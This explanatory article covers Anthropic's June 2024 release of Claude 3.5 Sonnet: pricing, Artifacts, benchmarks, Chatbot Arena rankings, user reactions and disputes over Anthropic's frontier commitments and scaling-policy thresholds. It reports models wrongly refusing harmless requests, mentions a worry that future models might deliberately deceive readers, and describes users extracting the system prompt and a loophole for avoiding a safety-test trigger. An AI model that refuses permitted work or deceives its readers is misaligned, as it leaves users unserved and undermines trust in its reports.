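# The release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its first week, June 2024

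## What Anthropic released on 20 June 2024

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a large language model that the American company Anthropic released on 20 June 2024. On the same day the company introduced Artifacts, a feature that shows code, documents or web pages made by Claude in a window beside the conversation. Researchers who had left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in San Francisco in 2021, as Goldman recounts in *Anthropic’s rivalry with OpenAI heats up* (2024).

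A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), Anthropic's technical document for the preceding generation, describes how the model produces an answer. The model predicts the next small piece of text from the conversation so far, including its own output, then adds that piece and repeats the process. It cannot change what it has already produced, and it can use only the text inside its context window, the maximum amount it can take in at once. After training its models to predict text, Anthropic trains them further with human feedback and a written list of principles, so that they give useful answers and decline harmful requests.

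In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 in three sizes. Opus was the largest and most capable, Haiku the fastest and cheapest, and Sonnet stood between them. Per million tokens of input and output, Opus cost $15 and $75, Sonnet $3 and $15, and Haiku $0.25 and $1.25, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2024, *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*). Sonnet ran the free version of the Claude chatbot, while Opus came with a $20-a-month subscription (DeepLearning.AI, *Anthropic introduces Claude 3, a new trio of multimodal models*). The main rivals that June were GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched in May, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in up to a million tokens at once.

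### A mid-tier model above the old top tier

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the mid-sized model, was the first release in Anthropic's 3.5 generation. In its announcement, Anthropic reported that the model beat Claude 3 Opus on a wide range of tests and ran twice as fast, at the same price as Claude 3 Sonnet. British government testers had examined the model before release. Anthropic kept it at AI Safety Level 2, the level under its own rules for models it judges not to pose a risk of catastrophic harm.

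Anyone could use the model for free on the Claude website and in the iPhone app, and subscribers got higher usage limits. Free users moved in one day from the second-best Claude model to the best one, which was better than the model subscribers had been paying for. Developers could use it through Anthropic's API, which lets other programs send requests to the model, or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, would not tell Goldman how large the model was or how the company had trained it.

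Developers pay by the token, the unit of text a language model processes. A token may be a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. LifeArchitect.ai (2024), in *2024 Claude-3.5-sonnet-prompt*, counts about 3,700 tokens in a text of about 2,800 words, or roughly four tokens for every three words. At that rate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 200,000-token context window holds about 150,000 words, as much as a long novel.

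Suppose a company wants a 1,500-word summary of a 30,000-word report. The report is about 40,000 input tokens, and the summary is about 2,000 output tokens. The table gives the cost on the two Claude models and on GPT-4o. In *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Willison (2024) listed GPT-4o's prices as $5 and $15 on the day of the release.

| Model | Input: 40,000 tokens | Output: 2,000 tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
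| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.12 | $0.03 | $0.15 |
| Claude 3 Opus | $0.60 | $0.15 | $0.75 |
| GPT-4o | $0.20 | $0.03 | $0.23 |

Any job costs 80% less on Claude 3.5 Sonnet than on Opus, because Sonnet's input and output prices are both one fifth of Opus's. The saving over GPT-4o depends on the mix of input and output. A job that is almost all input costs about 40% less on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and one that is almost all output costs about the same. The GPT-4o comparison is slightly less exact because OpenAI divides text into tokens differently. A follow-up question about the same report costs about as much as the first, because the whole conversation, including the report, is sent again as input.

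### How Artifacts worked

Before Artifacts, someone who asked a chatbot for a small program usually had to copy the code into other software to run it. DeepLearning.AI, in *Claude Advances the LLM Interface*, points out that the extra steps slowed down developers and confused everyone else. Artifacts could show a working page next to the chat. On the first day, Willison asked for and got a web app with interactive controls that would teach him about Mandelbrot fractals, and he called the results "spectacular". The feature also worked with older Claude models.

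Most of what outsiders knew about how Artifacts worked came from users who got Claude to print its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. Anthropic left the Artifacts instructions out when it published other system prompts in August 2024, then promised to add them, as VentureBeat's *Anthropic to release system prompts for Artifacts* reported. The users' copies are reconstructions, but probably good ones. *The Claude Artifacts system prompt (or message)* (njpearman, 2024) describes a version that a programmer pieced together from his own chats later that summer. It shares several oddly specific lines with the text that LifeArchitect.ai dates to June 2024.

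Users turned the feature on in a "feature preview" menu and then made requests as usual. The instructions give the example of a request for a Python script that calculates factorials. Before writing the script, the model had to write a hidden sentence on whether the result should have its own window. Good candidates were self-contained pieces of more than 15 lines that the user would probably edit or reuse outside the conversation. Short snippets and explanations belonged in the chat, and when in doubt, the model was not to create an artifact. njpearman did not find the hidden sentence in the data his browser received and inferred that Anthropic's servers had removed it.

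If the answer was yes, the model wrote the script between an opening and a closing tag, markers that software can detect. The opening tag included a title, a short identifier such as "factorial-script", and a type. The types covered program code, text documents, web pages, vector images, diagrams and small interactive components written with React, a library for web interfaces. The Claude website then moved everything between the tags from the reply to the side window and left a link in the chat. The window displayed the content according to its type, so plain code appeared as text and a web page ran as a page.

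Running model-written code carries some risk, and the team that built Artifacts told the journalist Gergely Orosz that containing it had been the hardest part. *How Anthropic built Artifacts* (Willison, 2024) quotes the interview and reports that the team ran each artifact in an isolated frame with limited network access, so that a malicious one could not reach the user's Claude session.

Revisions worked the same way. In the example, the user next asks for a script that handles invalid input. The model writes another hidden sentence classifying the request as a change to existing work, then produces the entire script again under the old identifier, so the website can treat it as a new version of the same item and let the user switch between versions. The instructions explicitly required full rewrites and forbade placeholders such as "rest of the code remains the same", but njpearman got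 complete files in the first few turns of a chat and then more and more placeholders as the chat grew.

On 9 July 2024 Anthropic began letting users publish their artifacts and adapt other people's (Willison, 2024, *Claude*). On 27 August it made Artifacts available to all Free, Pro and Team users and added them to its mobile apps. Users had made tens of millions by then, according to Anthropic's *Artifacts are now generally available*. In June 2025 Anthropic let artifacts send requests to Claude, so users could build and share small AI applications. Willison explained that each visitor's use was billed to that visitor's own account. Ghodrati inspected the traffic between browser and server and found that Claude now creates artifacts with a dedicated software tool instead of the tags. In June 2026 Anthropic added artifacts to Claude Code, its programming agent, where they are private web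 pages built from a working session (Digital Applied, 2026).

### Mowshowitz and "AI #70"

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz covers AI in his newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*. Its numbered weekly issues collect news, research papers and arguments from social media, along with his comments. He writes from the view that advanced AI could kill everyone, and the issues have regular headings for people who share that worry and people who don't. He also reviews AI products as a heavy user of them.

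Mowshowitz reviewed Claude 3.5 Sonnet separately on 24 June 2024. Three days later, in his weekly issue *AI #70*, he called it "the clear best model" and its release "by far the biggest story". He limited the verdict to the present because he expected OpenAI to retake the visible lead with its next major model. The issue has 22 sections, but he described the week as otherwise quiet and used the time to work through a backlog. It included the previous month's international AI summit in Seoul and a report by the research organization RAND on the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

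### Later versions and retirement

The June announcement promised two more models "later this year", Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Opus. Anthropic announced the Haiku model on 22 October 2024 in *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), along with an upgraded Sonnet that was notably better at coding and cost the same as the first. The upgrade kept the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so only the date in the technical identifier distinguishes the two. Developers could also try "computer use", an experimental ability to operate a computer using screenshots, mouse movements and typing.

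The October announcement did not mention Opus. The same day, Willison (2024) wrote in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* that it looked as if Anthropic might have cancelled the model. In November, Bloomberg reported that the timetable had slipped (carried by NDTV as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*). A spokesperson told Bloomberg that removing the Opus wording from Anthropic's website was a marketing decision to show only available models (quoted in Willison, 2024). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, still said that the model would arrive "at some point", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*.

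A rumor held that Claude 3.5 Opus existed and that Anthropic had used it to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a January 2025 essay that Willison quotes, Amodei denied that any larger or more expensive model was involved in training Sonnet, and said the training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. His denial, if true, rules out the rumored use of Opus but leaves open how far work on Opus had got. Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus. The next Opus model in *Model deprecations*, the company's list of current and retired models, is Claude Opus 4, whose identifier is dated May 2025.

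The same list supplies the retirement dates below.

| Model | Released | Price per million tokens, input / output | Retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 March 2024 | $15 / $75 | 5 January 2026 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4 March 2024 | $3 / $15 | 21 July 2025 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 13 March 2024 | $0.25 / $1.25 | 20 April 2026 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | $3 / $15 | 28 October 2025 |
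| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | 22 October 2024 | $3 / $15 | 28 October 2025 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | announced 22 October 2024 | $0.80 / $4 (from December 2024) | 19 February 2026 |

Anthropic told developers on 13 August 2025 that it would retire both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and requests to them began to fail on 28 October, sixteen months after the first release. That date applies to the platforms Anthropic runs; Amazon's Bedrock and Google's managed service set their own. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus, which Sonnet had surpassed, ten weeks after Sonnet but kept it available to paying subscribers because so many users were fond of it.

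The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that Anthropic shuts down most old models because running costs rise roughly in line with the number of models on offer. Anthropic made no exception for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It has pledged to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public for at least as long as the company exists, and it hopes to make past models available again at some point. In December 2026 it was directing developers who had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 5.5.

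## How tests and users judged the model

Anthropic published the first test results in its *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, a technical document released with the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Claude 3 Opus on every benchmark reported there, but its results against GPT-4o were mixed. The table gives six of the results, all from tests in which the models saw no worked examples beforehand. Anthropic took GPT-4o's scores from OpenAI's own publications.

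| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (Diamond set) | Answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | 59.4% | 53.6% | 50.4% |
| HumanEval | Write short Python functions from a description | 92.0% | 90.2% | 84.9% |
| MATH | Solve problems from school mathematics competitions | 71.1% | 76.6% | 60.1% |
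| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics | 88.3% | 88.7% | 85.7% |
| MMMU | Answer college-level questions about images | 68.3% | 69.1% | 59.4% |
| ChartQA | Answer questions about charts | 90.8% | 85.7% | 80.8% |

Some of these margins are tiny. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led GPT-4o by three of the 164 problems on HumanEval and by about 11 of the 198 questions on GPQA. Anthropic also claimed a new record on MMLU, based on the 90.4% the model scored after seeing five worked examples. Anthropic had no GPT-4o score for that setup, and GPT-4o was slightly ahead when the prompts matched.

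GPQA attracted the most attention because people with doctorates have taken it too. According to lifearchitect (2024), in *The Memo*, they score 65% in their own field and 34% in general, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the first language model to pass 65%. It scored 67.2% when it answered each question 32 times and Anthropic counted the most common answer. With one attempt per question, it scored 59.4%, below the specialists.

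Anthropic also measured refusals. XSTest includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly refused 1.7% of them, compared with 8.3% for Opus. On harmless prompts from real chatbot users, it refused 11.0%, slightly fewer than Opus at 11.9% but more than the cheaper Claude 3 Haiku at 6.6%.

### The internal coding test

Anthropic's most striking result came from its own test, built from real pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase, such as bug fixes or new features. For each problem, the model received an open-source project's code and a plain-language description of the change to make. It then searched the project and edited the relevant files, usually three or four and sometimes as many as twenty. It could run its code, read the errors and try again in a sealed environment with no internet access.

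After the model finished, Anthropic ran the project's tests, including tests of the new fix or feature. The model never saw these tests, so it could not write code aimed only at passing them. A problem counted as solved only if every test passed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64% of the problems, Claude 3 Opus 38%, Claude 3 Sonnet 21% and Claude 3 Haiku 17%.

Anthropic's internal coding test is much closer to a programmer's job than HumanEval, and the gap between the two leading Claude models is far wider on it. But Anthropic did not publish the problems or say how many there were, and it gave no score for GPT-4o. The projects were also public, so some of the accepted fixes may have been in the models' training data.

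Anthropic asked raters to chat with its models and judge them on set tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's win rates over Opus, where 50% would mean no preference, were highest among experts in particular fields: 82% in law, 73% in finance and in philosophy, and 68% in medicine. The rates were 66% for work with documents, 62% for creative writing, 60% for coding and 56% for following instructions. The raters did not compare the model with GPT-4o.

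### Chatbot Arena

That comparison came four days after the release. In Chatbot Arena, visitors write a prompt, read two answers and vote before learning which models wrote them. On 24 June, LMSYS announced that Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first in coding, first in hard prompts and second overall, behind GPT-4o (quoted in VentureBeat). The hard-prompts category was a month old. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) explains that it selects prompts that meet several criteria, such as complexity and the need for domain knowledge.

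Some accounts rank the model second in hard prompts because they reflect later results. By the end of August, a newer version of GPT-4o had taken first place and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was tied for second.

Mowshowitz had expected the model to take the top place overall, probably by a decent margin. He thought the win rates from Anthropic's raters were too high for the Arena, where both the questions and the voters are different, and guessed about 60%. The Arena's scores allow a check. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, a study of Arena votes, use this formula for the expected win rate of model A over model B, where s is a model's score and a tie counts as half a win:

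P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_B − s_A) / 400))

A 60% win rate therefore requires a gap of 400 × log10(0.6 / 0.4), or about 70 points. LMSYS's *The Multimodal Arena is Here!* (2024) prints the formula with e in place of 10, which would make the gap 162 points. This appears to be a slip, because a worked example in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) gives a 63% win rate for a 90-point gap, and only the version with 10 produces that figure.

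The same LMSYS post also scores the models on prompts that included an image, using votes cast between 10 and 25 June. GPT-4o scored 1226, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1209 and Opus 1084. At those scores, Sonnet would beat Opus 67% of the time, and GPT-4o would beat Sonnet 52% of the time. On the main text leaderboard, The Digital Insider's *Google’s Gemini 1.5 Pro dethrones GPT-4o* gives August scores of 1,286 for GPT-4o and 1,271 for the leading Claude model, so GPT-4o would again win 52% of the time. Sonnet's lead over Opus was much smaller for text than for images, at about 27 points in later scores, or a win rate of 54%. Mowshowitz's guess was therefore too high for text and too low for images.

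Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o also scored almost the same on two automated tests. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet is powerful, inexpensive, and speedy*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led, with GPT-4o just behind, on MixEval, which matches questions from the web with similar ones from existing benchmarks. On Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, where GPT-4 compares each model's answers to 500 prompts with those of an older model, GPT-4o scored 0.668 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.666.

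### Correcting for length and formatting

In *AI #70*, Mowshowitz found it odd that GPT-4o did so well in the Arena, since in his own use it was fine but not that good. Others had similar doubts about the rankings, and in August 2024 LMSYS tested one explanation, that voters were rewarding long and neatly formatted answers.

The ordinary method gives each model a single number for its strength, chosen so that the predicted results fit the votes as closely as possible. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* added the length of the answers and their use of headers, bold text and lists to the calculation. Each feature is measured as the difference between the two answers divided by their total. A difference of 20 tokens therefore counts as large between answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but as almost nothing between answers of 520 and 500. The calculation then estimates how much voters favor each feature,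 and the strength numbers account for what the features don't explain. Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031.

| Model | Overall rank, before and after | Hard-prompts rank, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 (tied) |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 5 → 2 | 2 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |

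Both Claude models rose after the correction for style, so their style had been losing them votes. The May version of GPT-4o also rose and stayed ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet overall. The correction put Claude 3.5 Sonnet in front only on hard prompts. LMSYS warned that the method can overcorrect because it cannot fully separate length from quality. An answer that works through a reasoning problem step by step is longer and may also be better.

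Broader criticism followed in 2025. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, Singh and colleagues showed in "The Leaderboard Illusion" that Arena rankings depend on which models the site puts into its battles and how often. Singh and colleagues also argued that old votes stop representing current performance as prompts change and models retire. Companies can also tune models to rank higher. Willison quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, saying that the model Meta released ranked lower because it had "no tuning for that at all".

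Voters may have become harder to please, but this is unlikely to have affected the order of the models in the 2024 rankings. Chen and colleagues examined 1.26 million votes on pairs of unchanged models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of votes calling both answers bad rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. But in 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change.

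### What users reported

Users were most enthusiastic about coding. Willison thought on the first day that the model was probably the best one available. The programmer sankalp, in *Is Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet All You Need*, found it much better at coding than GPT-4o and noticeably better than Opus. Minh Nhat Nguyen, one of the users quoted in *AI #70*, had written and merged thousands of lines of code with it and could not recall any errors; when something failed, his instructions had usually been too vague. Another, posting as Heraklines, preferred it for routine work but still used GPT-4o for anything mathematical, which fits the MATH scores. These users try new models in their first week and post about them, so their reports are weak evidence of how ordinary users found the model.

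The sharpest criticism in *AI #70* came from Teortaxes, a pseudonymous commentator on X. He argued that Anthropic was bad at training models to follow instructions and that people were silly to move automated systems to Sonnet because it seemed smart. He said it reasoned oddly about trivial instructions while presenting itself as cleverer than it was, though he did not think it less intelligent than GPT-4o. He also thought that encouraging a model to talk as if it were a person could increase the risk of an AI takeover.

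Mowshowitz replied that if most people got better results after switching to Sonnet, he was inclined to believe them. He doubted that the trouble with instructions was serious but said he would watch for more complaints. On takeover risk, he thought the behavior was a sign of an underlying problem, which would remain if Anthropic merely trained the model to stop talking that way. Anthropic's raters had preferred the model to Opus for following instructions, but only 56% of the time, one of the smallest gains they recorded. That result doesn't show whether GPT-4o was better at it, as Teortaxes believed.

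Colin Fraser, a frequent critic of claims about language models, asked how Anthropic could speak of substantially improved reasoning when the model failed puzzles that a six-year-old could solve. Mowshowitz answered that people choose these puzzles because children can solve them and language models can't. Earlier models had failed in the same way. He added that Anthropic could have trained its model on the well-known examples to avoid looking foolish, and deserved credit for not doing so. His answer explains why such failures are easy to find, but it doesn't refute Fraser's point, because a model that matches a puzzle to the wrong familiar pattern may do the same with a real problem.

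Users also discussed how far to trust the model without checking its work. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at Anthropic, often asked it to explain machine-learning papers. He thought this was probably more accurate than skimming them himself, and far faster. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, asked how he verified the answers. Leike said that he sometimes looked at the paper but often didn't. Mowshowitz thought this was sensible, since people who skim papers make mistakes too and only some statements are worth checking. But he worried that a future model might deliberately deceive its readers, and that people who had stopped checking would be easy to fool.

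### Was this recursive self-improvement?

Anthropic's staff were among the heaviest users. Alex Albert, an employee, wrote that everyone from people with no coding experience to veteran engineers was using Claude to write code that saved them hours. He said it was the first model he had seen change the timelines of some of the best engineers he knew.

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, replied that this was what recursive self-improvement looks like in practice. The term describes AI that helps to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. Many people who worry about AI regard it as the route to a sudden loss of control. The policy writer Dean Ball answered that it was people using powerful tools to do their work. Trevor Levin, of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote that the term had once meant a system able to improve itself without human help, but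 that people now applied it to any feedback loop in which AI is useful for building later AI.

Levin's distinction explains much of the disagreement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was plainly useful to the people building its successors but could not build one alone. Mowshowitz thought the label mattered less than the rate of progress. Each improvement in AI reduces the labor, time and computing power needed for the next one, but the next one is also harder to find. If the savings grow faster than the difficulty, progress accelerates. If they don't, AI remains a tool that makes engineers more productive, which he considered a good thing. He claimed only that this acceleration might be closer than people had thought, not that it had started.

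Nobody had measured how much the model sped up Anthropic's work in June 2024, so the dispute rested on anecdotes like Albert's. The nonprofit METR, which tests what AI models can do on their own, has since published an independent assessment of how much AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic in October 2026.

### The forecasts and later measurements

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Most of its tasks involve software. *AI Doubling Rate*, by dmccreary, lists METR's original figures as 6.4 minutes for Claude 3 Opus, 9.2 for GPT-4o and 18.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was level with GPT-4o in conversation but could handle tasks twice as long when it had to act for itself. This supports the programmers who saw a large improvement, and it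 matches Anthropic's internal coding test better than the Arena's overall ranking does.

Mowshowitz correctly forecast that OpenAI would probably retake the visible lead, but he was mostly wrong that it would do so with GPT-5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet entered the Arena second overall, behind OpenAI. Google took first place at the start of August 2024, and OpenAI retook it on 14 August with an updated GPT-4o, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI knocks Gemini off the top of chatbot leaderboard* (2024) reported. In September OpenAI's o1-preview passed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's time horizon, reaching 22 minutes. GPT-5 did not arrive until August 2025. Its time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes was then the longest of any model tested, but it was not among the four models tied for first in LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* from that October. Those were one model from Google, two from Anthropic and OpenAI's older GPT-4.5.

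Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed competitive longest in coding. In May 2025, it was still tied for first among the 14 models in LMArena's *Copilot Arena* (2025), where programmers vote on suggested code.

Albert had forecast that within a year language models would write a large percentage of all code. He gave no figure, so the forecast is hard to score. In April 2025 Sundar Pichai said that well over 30% of new code at Google involved AI suggestions, and Satya Nadella estimated that software had written 20% to 30% of the code in Microsoft's repositories. If a quarter or a third is a large percentage, Albert was right about companies like these, though their figures do not cover code written elsewhere. By December 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies.

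GPT-5, released a little over a year later, had a time horizon about seven times as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on METR's original tasks. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% (METR, 2026), so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimate of 18.7 minutes might also change on the newer tasks. The revision also made progress since 2024 look faster, reducing the estimated doubling time for time horizons from 109 days to 89.

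## Whether the release broke with Anthropic's stance on the frontier

Some critics saw the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a broken promise. Whether it was depends on what Anthropic had promised about the frontier, the highest level of ability among publicly available models, and on whether this model raised it. Some people also worried that raising the frontier would make rival companies move faster. These questions were often argued together, though the evidence for each is quite different.

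### What Anthropic had said

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and kept it in-house. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that the company wanted to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities" and used the model for safety research first. It began releasing Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

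The essay describes a trade-off. Anthropic believed that the most serious safety problems might appear only in models close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. A company far behind the frontier could not study those problems and methods, but a company that built such models might speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. Anthropic called this a balancing act and did not promise to stay behind the frontier. Its account of the first Claude even suggests that the model was still somewhat ahead when it came out, because it describes the gap only as having narrowed.

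A reader made that point in the comments on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI discuss it. An Anthropic employee had recently told this reader that the company wanted to be near the front of the pack, so that its research stayed relevant, but not at the very front, where it would intensify the race.

Two people reported hearing something firmer from Dario Amodei. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, came away believing the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The writer Gwern Branwen talked with Amodei at some length in late October 2022. As he understood it, Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for its own research but release only second-best ones to the public, waiting for another company to raise the level before catching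 up. Branwen thought the first two generations of Claude fitted that policy. Claude 2 could take in more text than its rivals, but it was clearly weaker than GPT-4.

Both men reported impressions and neither produced a written promise, but their accounts are similar enough that Amodei probably did say something of the kind. He may have meant it at the time. Branwen's conversation was about a month before ChatGPT came out and almost a year before Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the tests and safeguards a model needs. One LessWrong commenter guessed that Anthropic had intended to match the frontier without advancing it, but gave up that plan in late 2022 or early 2023 as competition grew. If so, both accounts were accurate but out of date by 2024, and Anthropic had not told the people who still relied on them.

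### The dispute over Claude 3

The accounts became a public issue in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. When asked, Anthropic said it had no policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art, and added that it considered Claude 3 noticeably beyond it. Others thought the model had barely moved the frontier, if at all, in which case Anthropic had kept even the promise Moskovitz remembered.

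Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that even before he joined, he had never had the impression that the company would refuse to advance the state of the art. He remembered a looser strategy of thinking carefully about each release. By 2024, he said, the RSP had replaced that strategy with a more definite rule that Anthropic would build and release models only within its written commitments.

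Another commenter objected that this ignored the main problem, which was that Anthropic, even without an explicit promise, had left an investor with a false impression and might have benefited from it. Branwen said he would probably stop sharing ideas with the company for a while.

### The positions in June 2024

Mowshowitz thought Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly advanced the frontier, though he saw room for doubt about Claude 3. The coding and time-horizon results support him, but Chatbot Arena's voters ranked the model slightly below GPT-4o. The advance was small compared with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so a defender of Anthropic could still say that the model had not "meaningfully" advanced the frontier. A LessWrong commenter could imagine people at Anthropic believing this, partly through motivated reasoning.

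Anthropic's employees instead said that not advancing the frontier had been one consideration among several, that the company had held back the first Claude for that reason, and that nobody had ever promised more. Mikhail Samin, a critic of the company, answered with screenshots of the Moskovitz and Branwen accounts.

Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic had made clear that it would try to avoid advancing the frontier and saw doing so as a downside. He found no hard commitment that it had broken. But he thought the company had shown it was willing to give one impression of what it would do and then act differently, and he advised readers to watch closely which of its statements were binding. He also complained that Anthropic had responded to the confusion by saying almost nothing about its plans.

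A LessWrong post on the release similarly criticized Anthropic for failing to clarify its commitments after the March dispute, though it accepted that the company might reasonably not feel bound by what Amodei had told Moskovitz. One commenter recommended treating any AI company's commitment as a statement of its current intentions unless a court or regulator could enforce it.

Mowshowitz's reading fits the evidence best. It explains both the private assurances and the lack of a public promise, whereas the employees' version does not explain why Moskovitz and Branwen both believed there was a policy.

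### The effect on rivals

An Anthropic employee doubted that the company's releases sped up the race, because Google and others were already competing hard. On the other side, Mowshowitz cited a joke by Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, that Anthropic was controlled opposition meant to frighten OpenAI's technical staff.

Mowshowitz found it plausible that the effect on other companies was small, and more so as the number of competitors grew, because a company already moving as fast as it can can't speed up in response. But he had trouble believing that a model like Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't push some people at those companies to work faster or worry a little less about safety.

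Google and OpenAI took the lead in Chatbot Arena in August 2024 with improved models, but that doesn't settle whether Anthropic's release broke with its stance on the frontier. The two companies were also competing with each other, and would probably have released improved models that summer even without Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### The rule that did apply

The RSP, first published in September 2023, has no rule against releasing a model that leads the frontier. The version in force in June 2024 required Anthropic to judge a release by the harm the model could do, regardless of what other companies had already released. The clause was meant to prevent a race to the bottom, in which each company excuses a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's. It permits a harmless model that leads the frontier and prohibits a dangerous one that trails it, which is roughly the reverse of what a promise to release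 only second-best models would do.

The RSP did require Anthropic to run its full set of tests for dangerous abilities whenever effective compute rose fourfold, and also after every three months of further improvements to a trained model. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better methods. The tests were supposed to include a buffer, so that a model that passed would still be a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous level. The next round of tests, due after a fourfold increase, would then come before a model could reach that level.

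Anthropic stated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached the fourfold threshold, measured from Claude 3 Opus, which had gone through the full tests. It tested the new model anyway, citing voluntary commitments to governments and the need to practice. The tests covered three areas:

- For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic tested the model's knowledge automatically and measured how much it helped people who were not experts.
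- For cybersecurity, the model had to find and exploit weaknesses in practice systems.
- For autonomy, it had to write code of professional quality that passed preset tests.

In each area Anthropic set a score as an early warning. If the model had exceeded any of these scores, a council including the company's Responsible Scaling Officer and outside experts would have decided whether it needed closer testing or stronger protection. A model trained to decline harmful requests can look less capable than it is, so Anthropic also used internal techniques to get answers without refusals. The company acknowledged that the results might still be too low, because such a model may hedge even when it answers.

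Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more capable than Opus in the risky areas but stayed below every warning score, and Anthropic rated it ASL-2. The UK AISI also tested a near-final version, and METR made an initial assessment of its autonomy. Anthropic published neither the warning scores nor the model's results. Mowshowitz doubted there was a real safety problem, but he noted that Google had disclosed far more about Gemini 1.5 and asked why Anthropic had not done the same.

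### Was fourfold too much?

The sharpest objection was to the threshold for requiring the full tests. Success on Anthropic's internal coding test had risen from 38% to 64%, which a LessWrong commenter called a near doubling (it is an increase of about two thirds). The commenter thought it wild that such a jump did not trigger the rule. The coding test closely resembles the one Anthropic used for autonomy, so the gain came in an area the RSP was supposed to watch. The commenter suggested lowering the threshold, or at least having Anthropic forecast a model's scores on tests of dangerous abilities and requiring it to reconsider the rule if the model scored 10% or more above its forecast on one of them.

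Another commenter thought the problem was measuring progress by computation at all. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model) per token of training text. For a given amount of computation, the best results come from about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio known as Chinchilla-optimal after a DeepMind model. Companies often train a smaller model on much more text than that, because a small model is cheaper to run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at a fifth of the price of Opus, was probably such a model.

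The commenter imagined a company that trains three models in a row, where N is the number of parameters in the first.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Computation (FLOP) | Increase over previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal ratio | N | 20N | 6 × N × 20N = 120N² | |
| Smaller, with much more text | N/3 | 180N | 6 × N/3 × 180N = 360N² | 3× |
| Larger, optimal ratio | 3N | 60N | 6 × 3N × 60N = 1080N² | 3× |

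The small model performs about as well as the first one and is cheaper to run, but it took three times the computation to train. The large model took three times as much again, and all of the gain in ability comes in that step. Both models use their computation efficiently. Neither step reaches the fourfold threshold, so the company never triggers it, even though the large model used nine times the computation of the first, which is far beyond the threshold.

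Someone pointed out in reply that the example counts plain computation, which the word "effective" is meant to correct for. If effective compute is inferred from a model's expected performance, the first two models have the same amount. The third then has nine times as much as either, so the full tests are due.

The first commenter had understood the term differently. Researchers also compare two designs at their optimal ratios, and if one needs a fifth of the computation for the same result, they multiply its computation by five. That correction accounts for better designs but not for the extra text, so the loophole remains. Neither commenter had seen a detailed account of how Anthropic did the calculation.

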